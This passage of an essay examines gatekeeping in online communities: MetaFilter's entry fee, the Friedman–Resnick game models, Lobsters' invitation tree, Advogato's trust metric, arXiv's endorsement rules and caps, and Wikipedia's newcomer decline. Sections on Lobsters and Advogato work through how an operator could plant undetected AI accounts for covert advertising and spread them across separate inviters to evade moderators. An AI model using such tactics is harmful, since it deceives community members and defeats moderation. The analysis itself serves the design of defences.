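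Suppose first that nobody can change names. The rule can then be to cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed it last time, and to defect once against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 immediately. If a tenth of the players leave each period, that player has a 90% chance of still being there in the next period, when the partner's retaliation lowers their payoff by 2, so the expected loss is 1.8. Breaking the rule brings no net gain as long as no more than half the players leave each period. Everyone cooperates, and the average payoff is 1.

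The rule fails when players can change names for free. A player can defect, collect 2, take a new name and meet the next partner as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. Repeating this earns 2 every period, while honest players get 1 or less.

In theory a harsher rule still works. If everyone defects forever once anyone defects, a new name gives no protection, because the punishment falls on the whole population. But players sometimes defect by accident, for instance when a connection drops mid-game, and some defect on purpose to spoil things for others. If 1,000 players each slip 1% of the time, about ten will slip in the first period, and nobody will ever cooperate again. Punishing for a limited time does not solve the problem, because in a large population someone slips in almost every period.

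### Paying one's dues

Distrust of newcomers still works when some players make mistakes or act maliciously. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established players. A player who misbehaves and takes a new name has to go through this again, so it is better to keep the old name and behave. Friedman and Resnick call this strategy "paying your dues".

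They calculate how often an established player must defect against a newcomer for the threat to work. With a large population and few mistakes, the share is

$$\hat q \approx \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period, this comes to about 58% of the meetings between an established player and a newcomer. Each defection takes 1 from the total payoff, since the pair gets 2 − 1 = 1 between them instead of 2. Established players meet newcomers in a fraction α(1 − α) of all cases, and multiplying that by the share above gives the average loss per player per period:

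$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

At 2% turnover, the community loses 1% of what full cooperation would give. The loss rises to 5.3% at 10% turnover and 14% at 25%. Each player loses about half a unit over a whole stay, however long it lasts, so communities whose members leave quickly lose the largest share.

Friedman and Resnick then prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better, for turnover below 30% and a population that is large in relation to the rate of mistakes. In any stable arrangement, established players must expect to do enough better than newcomers to make starting again unattractive. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to take from newcomers, since part of what a newcomer loses goes to someone else. Players can't punish only those who misbehaved, because a returning offender looks exactly like an honest newcomer. They could waive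 the dues after any period in which nobody defected, but a large population hardly ever has such a period.

Many customs look like dues. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers at once, and Magic card traders who expected people without a reputation to send first. The scolding that Usenet regulars gave beginners may have worked this way too, and so may Slashdot's lower starting score for anonymous commenters. Slashdot's method was milder, because commenters lost a point of visibility and nobody had to be unpleasant to them.

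The game assumes that newcomers already know the rules and only decide whether to follow them, so it leaves out the teaching that matters to some communities. That assumption fits the hoaxer and the green card lawyers but not a polite beginner on r/NoSleep. Friedman and Resnick call a deliberately slow registration process wasteful because nobody benefits from the time the newcomer spends. MetaFilter's week-long wait would be wasteful in that sense if newcomers learned nothing from it, but Haughey wanted a wait so that they would learn. New Public, a newsletter about online communities, describes teaching people how the site works as the main purpose of the wait and fee, and stopping spam and bots as a lesser one.

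### Entry fees and names for life

An entry fee can replace mistreatment of newcomers as a way to deter defection. If every new name costs enough, a player who defects and starts again loses more than the defection earned, so established players can treat newcomers well. A fee also doesn't require an authority to judge anyone's conduct, whereas with a forfeitable bond somebody must decide when a member has lost it. MetaFilter does have moderators who ban people, and its fee mainly makes those bans more expensive to evade.

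One of the two difficulties Friedman and Resnick found with charging a fee is what to do with the money. If the community shares it among members, nothing is wasted, but people may stay just to collect, and those who expect to leave soon will not get their fee back. If an owner keeps it, some people will not pay.

The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick give an example with 10% turnover and two groups of players, in which losing a given amount of money hurts the poor group a hundred times as much as the wealthy one. Players in a fully cooperative community earn 1 per period for ten periods on average, so a place there is worth 10 to either group, and a poor player will pay no more than that. But a fee of 10 costs a wealthy player the equivalent of only 0.1, while a single defection gains 1. The fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy, which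 is more than any poor player would pay. Friedman and Resnick write that the best available fee often shuts some people out and still fails to deter the richest.

They preferred to give each person a name that cannot be replaced. An intermediary would issue everyone at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" name for each community or group of communities, without learning which name went to whom. They compared the method to a letter in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name on the letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope too, which copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to the community. Cryptographic signatures can do the same with strings of numbers.

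People could still join under ordinary names, but everyone would distrust those, so in the model nobody uses them and the community gets the full cooperation of fixed names. Even large differences in wealth do not change this result. Someone could still get extra names by borrowing other people's identities. Someone also has to decide which forums each name covers. If one name served a group of medical forums, a hoaxer could disrupt only one of them, but a member of an alcoholics' group might not want other forums to recognise the name. Proof-of-personhood schemes now try to implement a similar idea.

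### What a $5 fee costs a spammer

Suppose a spammer pays $5 for each account and moderators ban each account after *n* posts. If each post earns *v* dollars, an account makes a profit of *nv* − 5 dollars, ignoring the cost of writing the posts. The spammer makes money only if a post earns more than 5/*n* dollars, which is the fee per post.

| Posts before the ban | Fee per post | Profit if a post earns 1 cent | Profit if a post earns 10 cents | Profit if a post earns $1 |
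|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | −$4.99 | −$4.90 | −$4.00 |
| 10 | 50 cents | −$4.90 | −$4.00 | $5 |
| 100 | 5 cents | −$4.00 | $5 | $95 |
| 1,000 | half a cent | $5 | $95 | $995 |

If accounts were free, every cell in the table would show a profit. The fee stops almost all cheap bulk spam as long as the moderators are reasonably quick. If Usenet had charged $5 an account and someone had closed each account after ten posts, Canter and Siegel's 5,500 or more green card posts would have cost them at least $2,750. The lawyers might still have paid, since a few clients could have covered the cost.

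How quickly moderators notice spammers matters as much as the size of the fee. If they notice a spammer after 200 posts, a $5 fee costs the spammer 2.5 cents a post, the same as a 25-cent fee if they notice after ten.

The waiting period does less against a patient spammer. It delays the start and adds some work, but the continuing expense is the fee. A spammer who wants one front-page advertisement a day, and who loses each account after a single post, can open an account every day and let it age for a week. The first advertisement appears on the eighth day, and another can follow every day for $5 each. At any time the spammer has spent about $35 on accounts that are still waiting, and each account also needs three harmless comments.

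A fee also does little against accounts that members do not recognise as unwanted. An AI account that leaves one agreeable comment a day for a year, and mentions a product in a few of them, costs its operator 1.4 cents a comment. An operator who earns a dollar from one comment in fifty would still make a profit. The $5 fee might stop somebody from running ten thousand such accounts for fun, but it would be unlikely to stop a company with an advertising budget.

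A troll who is not selling anything earns no *v* and pays the fee only for amusement. Haughey and several of the members whom Pileggi and colleagues interviewed thought the fee deterred casual trolls in particular. This is plausible, since someone who joins on a whim to annoy people may not want to look for a payment card first.

### Something Awful, Tablet and the Straight Dope

Something Awful, a humour site with large forums, also charges a one-time fee to join and sells members further privileges. Nuclear Monster's *Fees for Comments, Never Mind the Source* (2015) cited it and MetaFilter as proof that a popular community can charge for entry. The blog was responding to Tablet, an online magazine that had just begun charging readers $2 a day, $18 a month or $180 a year to comment. According to Nieman Lab (2015), Tablet's editor presented the charge as a gesture of commitment, meant to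 discourage the anonymous people who drag discussions down.

A one-time fee charges people who keep getting banned more than it charges loyal members. On MetaFilter, someone who stays for ten years pays $5 once, while someone who loses an account every month and rejoins pays $60 a year. Tablet charged loyal commenters $180 a year but let a troll in for $2. A recurring fee raises more money, but Tablet's prices were nearly the reverse of what would keep out repeat offenders. In the 2006 thread about sign-ups, some members wanted MetaFilter to charge every year. Another replied that old members who had drifted away would not bother to renew, and added, perhaps not quite seriously, that banning people often and making them pay to return would work. Relying on that income would give a site some reason to ban members who did not deserve it.

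In spring 2004 the message board of the Straight Dope, a newspaper column that answers readers' questions, began charging members to post. The fee was $14.95 a year, though a notice from The Straight Dope described a $9.95 rate for those who signed up early. *Life, Death, and Exile* presents statistics that a member collected before and after the change. Thirty per cent of the people who registered in April subscribed, apparently long-time readers taking the discount, and in May both registrations and subscriptions fell sharply. Members started fewer discussions, but each discussion got slightly more replies (21 on average, up from 20) and stayed active for longer.

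The member declined to say whether the charge was responsible. Registrations had been falling all year, and the owner had earlier restricted the board's bandwidth. The figures do show how much unwanted conduct a free board could attract. An extrapolation from a sample suggests that moderators had banned more than 2,000 people in five years, slightly more than one a day. About 39% of registered members had never posted. A fee would presumably have kept most of them away, with little loss to the board.

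### Who the fee shuts out

The $5 fee is the same whether a member writes one comment or ten thousand, so it weighs most on people with only one thing to say. A community often wants to hear from some of these people, such as a writer whose article is under discussion or an expert who notices a mistake, more than from its most talkative members. Haughey waived the fee for anyone involved in a post, such as someone whose book members were discussing, and gave free accounts to people he met at conferences.

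According to one participant in *What made you pay?*, Haughey also waived the fee for people who emailed to say they could not afford it. The participant wrote that the site had a surprising number of poor members and some homeless ones. The waiver answers part of Friedman and Resnick's objection, because it lets the site charge different people different amounts. It helps only people who know about it and are willing to ask a stranger. It also brings back a little of the hand-picking that Haughey had introduced the fee to avoid.

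The payment method was also an obstacle. In 2005 PayPal was the only way to pay, and one member would rather have paid $20 through another service. A payment also leaves a record that could connect a pseudonym with a real person, which might matter to someone asking about an illness or a marriage on Ask MetaFilter. By 2006 members could buy accounts as gifts, which helped people who knew a member.

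Anyone could read the site for free, but even people who only wanted to try taking part had to pay. Nobody has counted how many gave up at the payment page.

### A smaller site, paid for by its members

Pileggi and colleagues put MetaFilter's active membership at about 12,000, out of some 65,000 people who had taken part over the years. Haughey estimated that one member in ten had been active in the past month, which would be about 6,500. In December 2024, 2,800 people posted or commented, according to a member's reply to MetaFilter's January 2025 site update. Of those, 1,000 did so at least five times, and 83 at least fifty times. The estimates come from different methods, but the site has evidently shrunk a good deal.

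A fee could contribute to a loss of members, because it keeps reducing arrivals when there is no flood. In the model Lin and colleagues sketched for Reddit, if 300 people pay to join each month and 5% of members leave, the site settles at 6,000 members. If interest in the site falls and only 140 join each month, it settles at 2,800, even though members are no more likely to leave. But many web forums, including free ones, lost members to social networks in the same years, and the decline in MetaFilter's advertising would have hurt it anyway.

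The fee never paid for much beyond the server. In 2018 the site cost $38,000 a month to run and was $8,000 short because its income from Google's advertising and Amazon's referral payments had dropped (Willison, 2018). At the 2006 rate of ten a day, sign-ups would have brought in about $1,500 a month, or 4% of that cost. An earlier fall in income had forced staff cuts in May 2014, after which members began contributing voluntarily (MetaFilter, 2015).

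Members responded again in 2018, raising their regular contributions by almost $10,000 a month within two weeks of an appeal, to nearly half the budget, according to MetaFilter (2018). That did not last. By October 2022 the site had a new owner and too little in savings to keep covering its losses, according to another appeal (MetaFilter 2022). MetaFilter (2025) reports that the owner, the former moderator Jessamyn West, donated the company in December 2024 to a non-profit foundation run by a board of volunteers from the site. In the January 2025 discussion, a member reading the site's financial accounts noted that it had recently been spending about $20,000 a month on contractors. The paid moderators make the $5 fee effective, since an offender who keeps an account never has to pay for a second one.

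## Lobsters and arXiv: admission on a member's word

MetaFilter sold an account to any stranger with $5. Lobsters, a site where programmers post and discuss links about computing, is free, but a newcomer needs an invitation from an existing member. The programmer joshua stein founded it in 2012. He disliked the hidden moderation on Hacker News, a much larger site of the same kind that anyone can join.

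### How Lobsters holds inviters responsible

*Lobste.rs*, a guide for people who know Hacker News, says that Lobsters publishes a tree of who invited whom and shows each member's inviter on their profile. Members whose invitees cause trouble can lose the right to invite and, in bad cases, their accounts. They therefore risk more than the sponsors in Kraut and Resnick's design claims, who stake their reputations on newcomers.

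Lobsters records moderators' actions in a public log and rejects shadow banning, which hides an offender's posts from everyone else without the offender noticing. A site where anyone can register has a reason to keep some bans quiet, since an offender who notices can register again. Lobsters can ban people openly because they can return only if another member risks inviting them.

Lobsters has grown slowly. It had about 1,100 members in its early days and roughly 9,000 accounts by 2018, an average of 125 newcomers a month over six years. The invented forum's 500 regulars could have taught eight times as many. Some people who could get an invitation don't want one, because the site's norms are strict and it covers only computing. The blogger artlu wrote that the thinkers they most enjoy do not work well under such restrictive norms, but granted that the norms seem to make room for serious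 communication and cosy conversation.

The founder has mixed feelings too. stein (2023) wrote that he was proud of what he first built, "especially with the invite tree", but that Lobsters had not grown into what he hoped. He did not know how it had become a "laughing stock", and that made him sad. Somebody else had been running the site for several years by then. Nobody seems to have compared conduct on Lobsters with that on an open site covering the same subjects, so the case for its invitations rests mostly on their design.

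### One branch or fifty

Suppose an operator gets one AI account into a site like Lobsters, and that account and every one that follows it each invite another every month. After a year there would be 4,096 accounts. Unlike on Usenet or Reddit, they would all be linked by their invitations, so a moderator who catches any of them could trace the invitations back to the planted account and remove them all.

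Growth also makes the branch easier to catch. If each account has a 10% chance per month of giving itself away, the branch has about a one in five chance of surviving four months and a one in 760 chance of surviving six, because by the sixth month 32 accounts are at risk. Even if the accounts are convincing enough to lower the monthly chance to 0.1%, the branch has less than a 2% chance of lasting the year.

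A moderator might notice the shape of the branch even sooner. Every account in an invitation tree except the first has exactly one inviter, so members invite slightly less than one person each on average over their whole time on the site. A branch in which everybody invites someone every month therefore stands out.

An operator who understands this will not let the accounts invite one another. Fifty invitations from fifty honest members, whether bought (people resell invitations to most sites worth joining) or earned by making friends, put the accounts on fifty separate branches. Catching one account shows that its inviter was careless but doesn't help moderators find the other 49. If each account had a 10% chance of being discovered each month, about 27 would remain after six months, and at 0.1%, probably all fifty would.

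Removing a branch can also hurt honest people. A planted account might invite a few real enthusiasts as cover, and they might invite their friends. A moderator who starts the removal one level too high also removes the honest member who mistakenly invited the planted account. The tree shows who invited whom, but a moderator still has to decide where to cut.

### File-sharing sites and Bluesky

Private trackers used invitations before Lobsters did, and enforced their rules more strictly. A tracker is a site that connects people who share files, often illegally, through BitTorrent. On private ones such as the music tracker What.CD, which ran from 2007 to 2016, members had to upload enough relative to what they downloaded. Members who had contributed enough could invite others and were responsible for the people they invited. Anyone who sold or traded invitations risked a ban, sometimes along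 with everyone below them in the invitation tree.

These trackers had an advantage over discussion sites because software could measure how well members behaved by counting their uploads and downloads. A good record took months to build and disappeared with the account, so a tracker account was much harder to replace than a throwaway pseudonym. The trackers used the upload rule and invitations together, so it is hard to say how much either contributed. They also had reason to be cautious because an unwanted newcomer might be working for the police or a record company.

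Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, tried invitations on a much larger scale. From early 2023 until 6 February 2024, people could join only with a code, and the company gave each member a new one to share every week or two. The network had about 3 million accounts when it opened to everyone, and about a million more people joined within days. stein mentioned that a programmers' podcast had compared Bluesky's use of invitations for moderation with the Lobsters tree.

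The comparison is limited because someone who gives a code every two weeks to whoever asks has little idea whom they are admitting, and among 3 million accounts few people would check an inviter's name. Codes let the company control how fast it grew, but norms still needed enforcing. In July 2023, users complained loudly after accounts with racist slurs in their names got through.

### Advogato's limit on mistaken vouching

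On all these sites, a single mistaken invitation can let in any number of accounts, at least until a moderator notices. The programmer Raph Levien found a way to cap the damage. In 1999 he started Advogato, a site for free-software developers, where members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. Anyone could create an account, but to take part in the main discussions they needed certificates that came through a chain from a few people Levien trusted.

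Levien's "trust metric" decided which accounts to accept. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The administrator names one or more trusted accounts, called seeds.
2. The software measures how far each account is from the seeds, counting certificates along the shortest chain, and gives it a capacity. Accounts close to a seed get a large capacity and distant ones a small one.
3. Each account uses one unit of its capacity to be accepted, and it can pass the remaining units on to accounts it has certified.
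4. The software finds the way of passing units along that accepts the most accounts. An account that no unit reaches stays out.

Levien sorted accounts into good ones, bad ones and "confused" ones, meaning honest members who have certified a bad account. Bad accounts can receive units only through confused members, who each have one fewer to pass on than their capacity. So if *c* is a member's capacity,

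$$\text{bad accounts accepted} \;\le\; \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{confused}} (c_x - 1)$$

This formula does not depend on how many accounts the attacker creates. Suppose capacities fall from 800 at the seed to 200, 50, 12, 4, 2 and 1 as the distance grows, and one member with a capacity of 12 certifies the planted account. Even if that account certifies all 4,095 of its companions and they all certify one another, at most 11 of the 4,096 will get in. An operator who deceives fifty such members could get up to 550 accounts accepted, or up to 50 if the fifty are newer members with a capacity of 2.

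Levien's ceiling works best against the mass creation of accounts from one foothold. An invitation tree also exposes this attack, but the ceiling works automatically and before any damage is done. If an operator uses fifty separate deceptions, the ceiling limits what each one yields but doesn't keep the operator out.

The ceiling also applies to honest members. With one seed of capacity 800, the site can accept at most 800 people. To make room for 8,000, the administrator has to raise the capacities, which lets each confused member admit more bad accounts. Levien's measure covers only entry, so moderators still have to deal with what accepted members do afterwards. It also relies on most people certifying with some care. A member who certifies everyone as a courtesy counts as confused as soon as one of those people is an impostor, and nobody can tell from the outside how many such members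 there are.

### Endorsement at arXiv

By the 2020s arXiv, a much larger institution than any of these, was relying on members to vouch for newcomers. It is a free archive where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators who are experts in their subjects check that each submission is scholarly and relevant before it appears, but do not review it in detail.

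arXiv has long required a newcomer to have an endorsement before submitting a first paper in a subject. An endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the area, and only papers between three months and five years old count. The newcomer sends the endorser a six-character code, and the endorser enters it with a yes or a no. Endorsers should either know the person or see the paper. They need not check that it is correct, only that it belongs in the subject and that its author knows the basic facts of the field.

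arXiv used to endorse most newcomers automatically because they had an email address from a university or research institute. After visiting arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, Singh (2025) described how an influx of AI-written papers that only looked like scholarship threatened the archive, and how Ginsparg was fighting to keep it credible. On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped endorsing people for an institutional address alone, though those who had already posted in a section could keep posting there. In *Science*, Jones (2026) quotes Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, as saying that a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated, and that the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

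In mathematics, newcomers can still get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*. A doctoral student can qualify through a paper submitted by a supervisor, who has in effect vouched for the student by naming them as a co-author.

The age requirement for endorsers' papers is a strong defence against chains of planted accounts. Suppose an area requires four papers and an author can submit two a month. A new fake author needs two months to submit the papers and three more for them to age, so the account can first endorse another in its fifth month. If every account then endorses one more each month, the operator has 15 accounts after a year, compared with 4,096 on the site without a delay. Each paper would also have to get past a moderator.

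In other ways endorsement is weaker than the Lobsters tree. Endorsements are private between the endorser and arXiv's administrators, so other researchers can't see who let in a bad author. This spares careless endorsers public embarrassment, though arXiv can suspend their right to endorse. One endorsement also covers everything the author submits in that subject afterwards.

Endorsers who take the job seriously find it difficult. The computer scientist Monperrus gets more requests than he used to, which he attributes to generative AI, and now puts each applicant through three checks. He requires a LinkedIn profile with an identity verification badge, which he describes as a way to tell a genuine researcher from a fake account or a bot. He also requires a complete draft of the paper, which he skims and then runs through an automated AI review. An endorsement is supposed to reflect what a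 member knows about the applicant, but Monperrus mostly doesn't know the people who write to him, so he relies on LinkedIn to confirm their identity and on software to read their work.

### Two papers a month

The tighter endorsement rule did not stop the growth. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that the September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or one for every four or five papers. From 1 October, arXiv would accept only two submissions per person in a calendar month. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improved its tools and worked out good practice. She wrote that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and moderators had to restrain only the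 few who far exceeded it. Slow modems had also protected the first bulletin boards by accident.

Since 2024, a person has also been limited to three papers under consideration at once. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, noted that the new monthly cap counts submissions across all subjects, including rejected ones, but not papers submitted by a co-author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors submit. A group of five can still submit ten papers a month this way.

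arXiv's case for the cap was about fairness. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap came on top of other measures. In October 2025 arXiv had stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. In May 2026 it said it would ban people who submitted AI "slop" for a year.

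arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. Doubling in two years requires average growth of just under 3% a month, so the cap did not visibly reduce the total. But October is usually a busy month for arXiv, and the figure might have been higher without the cap.

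The total may be the wrong measure of the cap's effect. If everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,076 people submitted something that month, so most of the growth must now be coming from large numbers of people who each send in one or two. Those people need endorsements, and many evidently have them. But Dietterich complained about a small group of prolific submitters, and the cap could have cut their share of moderators' time even while the total rose. Data on delays and rejections would show whether it did.

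The cap and the endorsement rule depend on each other. The cap keeps an endorsed account from submitting a hundred papers, but operators could get around it by opening more accounts if each one didn't need an endorsement. Usenet's cancellers had this problem when spammers moved from provider to provider. Together, the two rules limit an operator to two papers a month for each endorser deceived, and moderators can still reject those papers.

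Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv was now letting its volunteers' available time determine how much science enters the record. She wrote that people using AI tools and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She disclosed that Claude, an AI model, had written the post from her rant and that she had revised it. She says submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, which is more believable than Gault's claim that all of computer science did. A sixfold rise across computer science would fit arXiv's total growth only if the field had made up less than a fifth of arXiv in 2024, and it made up far more.

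Avasthi is right that the cap restricts fast, careful researchers as well as careless ones. But even without the cap, volunteers' time would limit what arXiv publishes. Papers would wait in a queue, and whoever submitted the most would take up most of it.

### Vouching for programmers

Open-source software projects publish their code and usually accept changes from strangers, who submit them as "pull requests" on sites such as GitHub. Writing a plausible change used to take skill and several hours, so maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, could assume that a stranger who submitted one meant well. An AI can now write one in minutes, while a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is worthless.

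In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that stops people from contributing to a project that uses it until someone vouches for them. "AI eliminated the natural barrier to entry," he wrote in a post reproduced in *Vouch for an open source web of trust*, the notes to a programming podcast. In Hashimoto's description, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Vouch*, existing contributors vouch for someone with a comment and can also "denounce" very bad users, which blocks them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. On Ghostty, newcomers ask for a vouch by explaining in their own words what they want to change.

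It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that the project keeps the names in a plain list and that projects can combine their lists, so a contributor trusted by one does not have to start again at the next. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since an account that deceives the least careful project in the group gets into all of them, and Vouch has no equivalent of Advogato's ceiling. Denunciations could spread the same way, so a maintainer who loses their temper with a beginner could shut that person out of other projects too.

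Eleven days after Hashimoto created Vouch, the project had 3,024 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Stars show interest in Vouch, but it is harder to establish how many projects actually turn away unvouched strangers. It is also unclear whether those projects now receive better contributions or only fewer.

### Newcomers who know nobody

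How hard it is to get an introduction depends on whom you already know, whereas a fee is the same for everyone. A doctoral student can get an introduction by emailing a supervisor, but somebody who works alone has to persuade a stranger.

arXiv advises such people to find papers close to their own, see which of the authors can endorse, and write to one. It also tells them not to email many people at once or to keep asking the same one. Suppose one endorser in twenty says yes to a stranger. An applicant will need about twenty emails on average, and if each takes a week to answer or ignore, that is nearly five months before a moderator even sees the paper. When AI-written requests fill endorsers' inboxes and one in forty says yes, the honest applicant waits twice as long. Monperrus's checks are a kindness in this respect, because he tells strangers exactly what he wants. But they exclude anyone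 who will not give LinkedIn proof of identity.

*Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an independent researcher's exchange with arXiv's support staff in January 2026, a few days before the rule became stricter. The researcher argued that endorsement weighs more heavily on outsiders, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site already showed. The researcher contends that this breached US disability law, which applied because arXiv belonged to Cornell University, a recipient of federal money. No court has ruled on the claim. arXiv has since left Cornell to become an independent non-profit, according to its *latest news* page. Whatever the law says, the researcher has a fair practical complaint that arXiv makes entry depend on knowing someone but doesn't help people find anyone.

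Lobsters advises people without contacts to talk to a member they recognise, or to spend time in its public chat room until somebody there knows them well enough to invite them. Authors whose work a member has linked to can ask for an invitation. The chat room works reasonably well for sociable people with free evenings and good English, but it is also the obvious way in for an undetectable AI participant, which can spend unlimited time there.

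What.CD offered an interview to applicants who knew no members. They queued in a chat channel, and a volunteer questioned them about audio formats and the site's rules. Anyone willing to study the published preparation notes could get in, which suited a site that wanted people to learn its rules. The same test would admit any AI model with access to the notes.

The researcher who wrote to arXiv had proposed something similar, a provisional route in which arXiv staff would review a first paper from someone without an endorser. The researcher says arXiv never responded to the idea. It would be fairer to outsiders, but it would return the work of reading those papers to staff who were already handling 9,000 support tickets a month.

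## Wikipedia: norms kept at the cost of newcomers

arXiv asks newcomers for an endorsement before they submit anything. Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since 2001, lets strangers change most articles at once, usually without an account. Other volunteers, called editors, look at the change afterwards, and any of them can undo it, which they call reverting. Wikipedia therefore relies almost entirely on norm enforcement, and it had to enforce its norms through one of the fastest growth spurts of any online community.

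### Rules, bots and one-click tools

The English Wikipedia had hundreds of active editors in 2001 and thousands in 2004. The number peaked at 56,400 in March 2007, counting people who made at least five edits in a month. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) describes how the community coped with this growth.

Editors began by writing down their unwritten norms. By 2005 they had policies and guidelines that anyone could enforce, as well as non-binding essays. After several well-publicised libels, editors agreed to remove contentious, badly sourced claims about living people without waiting for a discussion. In 2006 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged them to care more about quality than quantity, and they began rejecting new articles at a much higher rate.

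Wikipedia's editors also wrote software to revert vandalism. In 2006 vandals were adding references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia, and an administrator called Tawker built a bot that spotted the pattern and reverted the edits. By 2012 a more sophisticated successor, ClueBot NG, was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds.

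Bots caught only blatant vandalism, so volunteers used their own tools to look for the rest. Huggle shows a queue of suspicious edits and lets a volunteer accept or reject each with a click. Twinkle adds a button that removes all of someone's latest changes to an article and sends them a ready-made warning. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users got their first message through such a tool.

With tools like these, the invented forum's regulars could have judged every newcomer, but hardly anyone would have taught them.

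### Who arrived and who stayed

After March 2007 the number of active editors fell steadily. Later newcomers may have been worse, in which case the patrollers were doing their job. To find out, Halfaker and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and read everything they had done in their first session. Without seeing the dates, two of the researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers sorted the newcomers into vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying in good faith but failing, and people making valuable contributions.

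The raters often disagreed about the finer distinctions, so the study combines the categories into good faith and bad faith. On 100 newcomers whom all five had rated, 93.6% of these simpler ratings matched the group's judgement.

The share of newcomers acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly level. The share of good-faith newcomers who had a first-session edit reverted rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share still editing after two months dropped from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

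Halfaker and colleagues then estimated how rejection affected newcomers' odds of staying, controlling for the year and the number of edits each newcomer had made. For good-faith newcomers, a revert lowered the odds by about 40%, and the deletion of their work lowered them by about 55%. Reverts made with a bot or tool seemed to do far more damage than those made by hand, but the sample contained so few of them that the extra effect could be anything from slight to nearly total. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, which included vandals, the use of a bot or tool halved the odds again.

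These reverts explain only a small part of the drop. The share of good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit rose by 12 percentage points. Even if all of those extra people had left because of the revert, the share who stayed would have fallen by only about 3 points, not the 14 it actually fell. Some of the rest may come from warnings, reverts after the first session, or deleted articles, which the 18.2% leaves out. The study's estimates also show newcomers becoming less likely to stay over time for reasons other than rejection. The study says that Wikipedia's defences caused the decline "at least in part". The numbers support that claim better than they support the subtitle, *How Wikipedia's Reaction to Popularity Is Causing Its Decline*.

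What happened after a revert may have mattered as much as the revert. A well-known Wikipedia essay advises editors to make changes boldly, to revert changes they dislike just as boldly, and then to discuss the matter on the article's talk page. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often an experienced editor answered when a reverted newcomer started that discussion:

| How the experienced editor had reverted | Share who answered |
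|---|---|
| By hand, 2005 | 67% |
| By hand, 2010 | 56% |
| With Twinkle | 53% |
| With Rollback, a bulk-revert feature | about 30% |
| With Huggle | 7% |

On 2,250 occasions, a newcomer tried to start a discussion after a bot had reverted their edit, but the main bots could not reply. After reading the samples, the researchers had the impression that most rejected good-faith newcomers had misunderstood a norm that somebody could have explained. Strict enforcement need not cause a visible decline. Members of r/NoSleep believed their strictly moderated subreddit had avoided one, but its moderators let writers correct a rejected story and submit it again.

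Changing the rules also became harder. In 2005 editors proposed 217 new policies and accepted 27. The next year they accepted 24 of 348, and by 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Edits to existing rules met more resistance every year, especially when they came from newer editors. Those editors wrote essays instead, which were not binding.

### The same curve on 740 other wikis

Several other explanations could account for Wikipedia's decline. Suh and colleagues argued in 2009 that the encyclopedia was filling up, leaving less to do and more to quarrel over. Halfaker and colleagues answer that editors had rated only 14,072 articles, or 0.362%, as "good", and that most of the thousand most important ones were still poor. But the easy work could have run out while most of the hard work remained, because improving a mediocre article on a big subject is much harder than starting a missing one.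 In 2009, newcomers were also editing articles four times as long as in 2004, and their edits were more likely to be rejected in longer articles.

Another possible explanation is that Facebook and smartphones, which spread in the same years, drew away people who would otherwise have edited Wikipedia. A study of one site cannot separate the effects of the site's age from those of outside changes in the same period.

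TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill's *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* studied hundreds of wikis that had started in different years. They were hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom, a company whose sites let fans write about games, television and other subjects. The sample was the top 1% of Wikia's wikis by number of registered editors. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's own newspaper, puts that at 740 wikis, while Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) gives 769.

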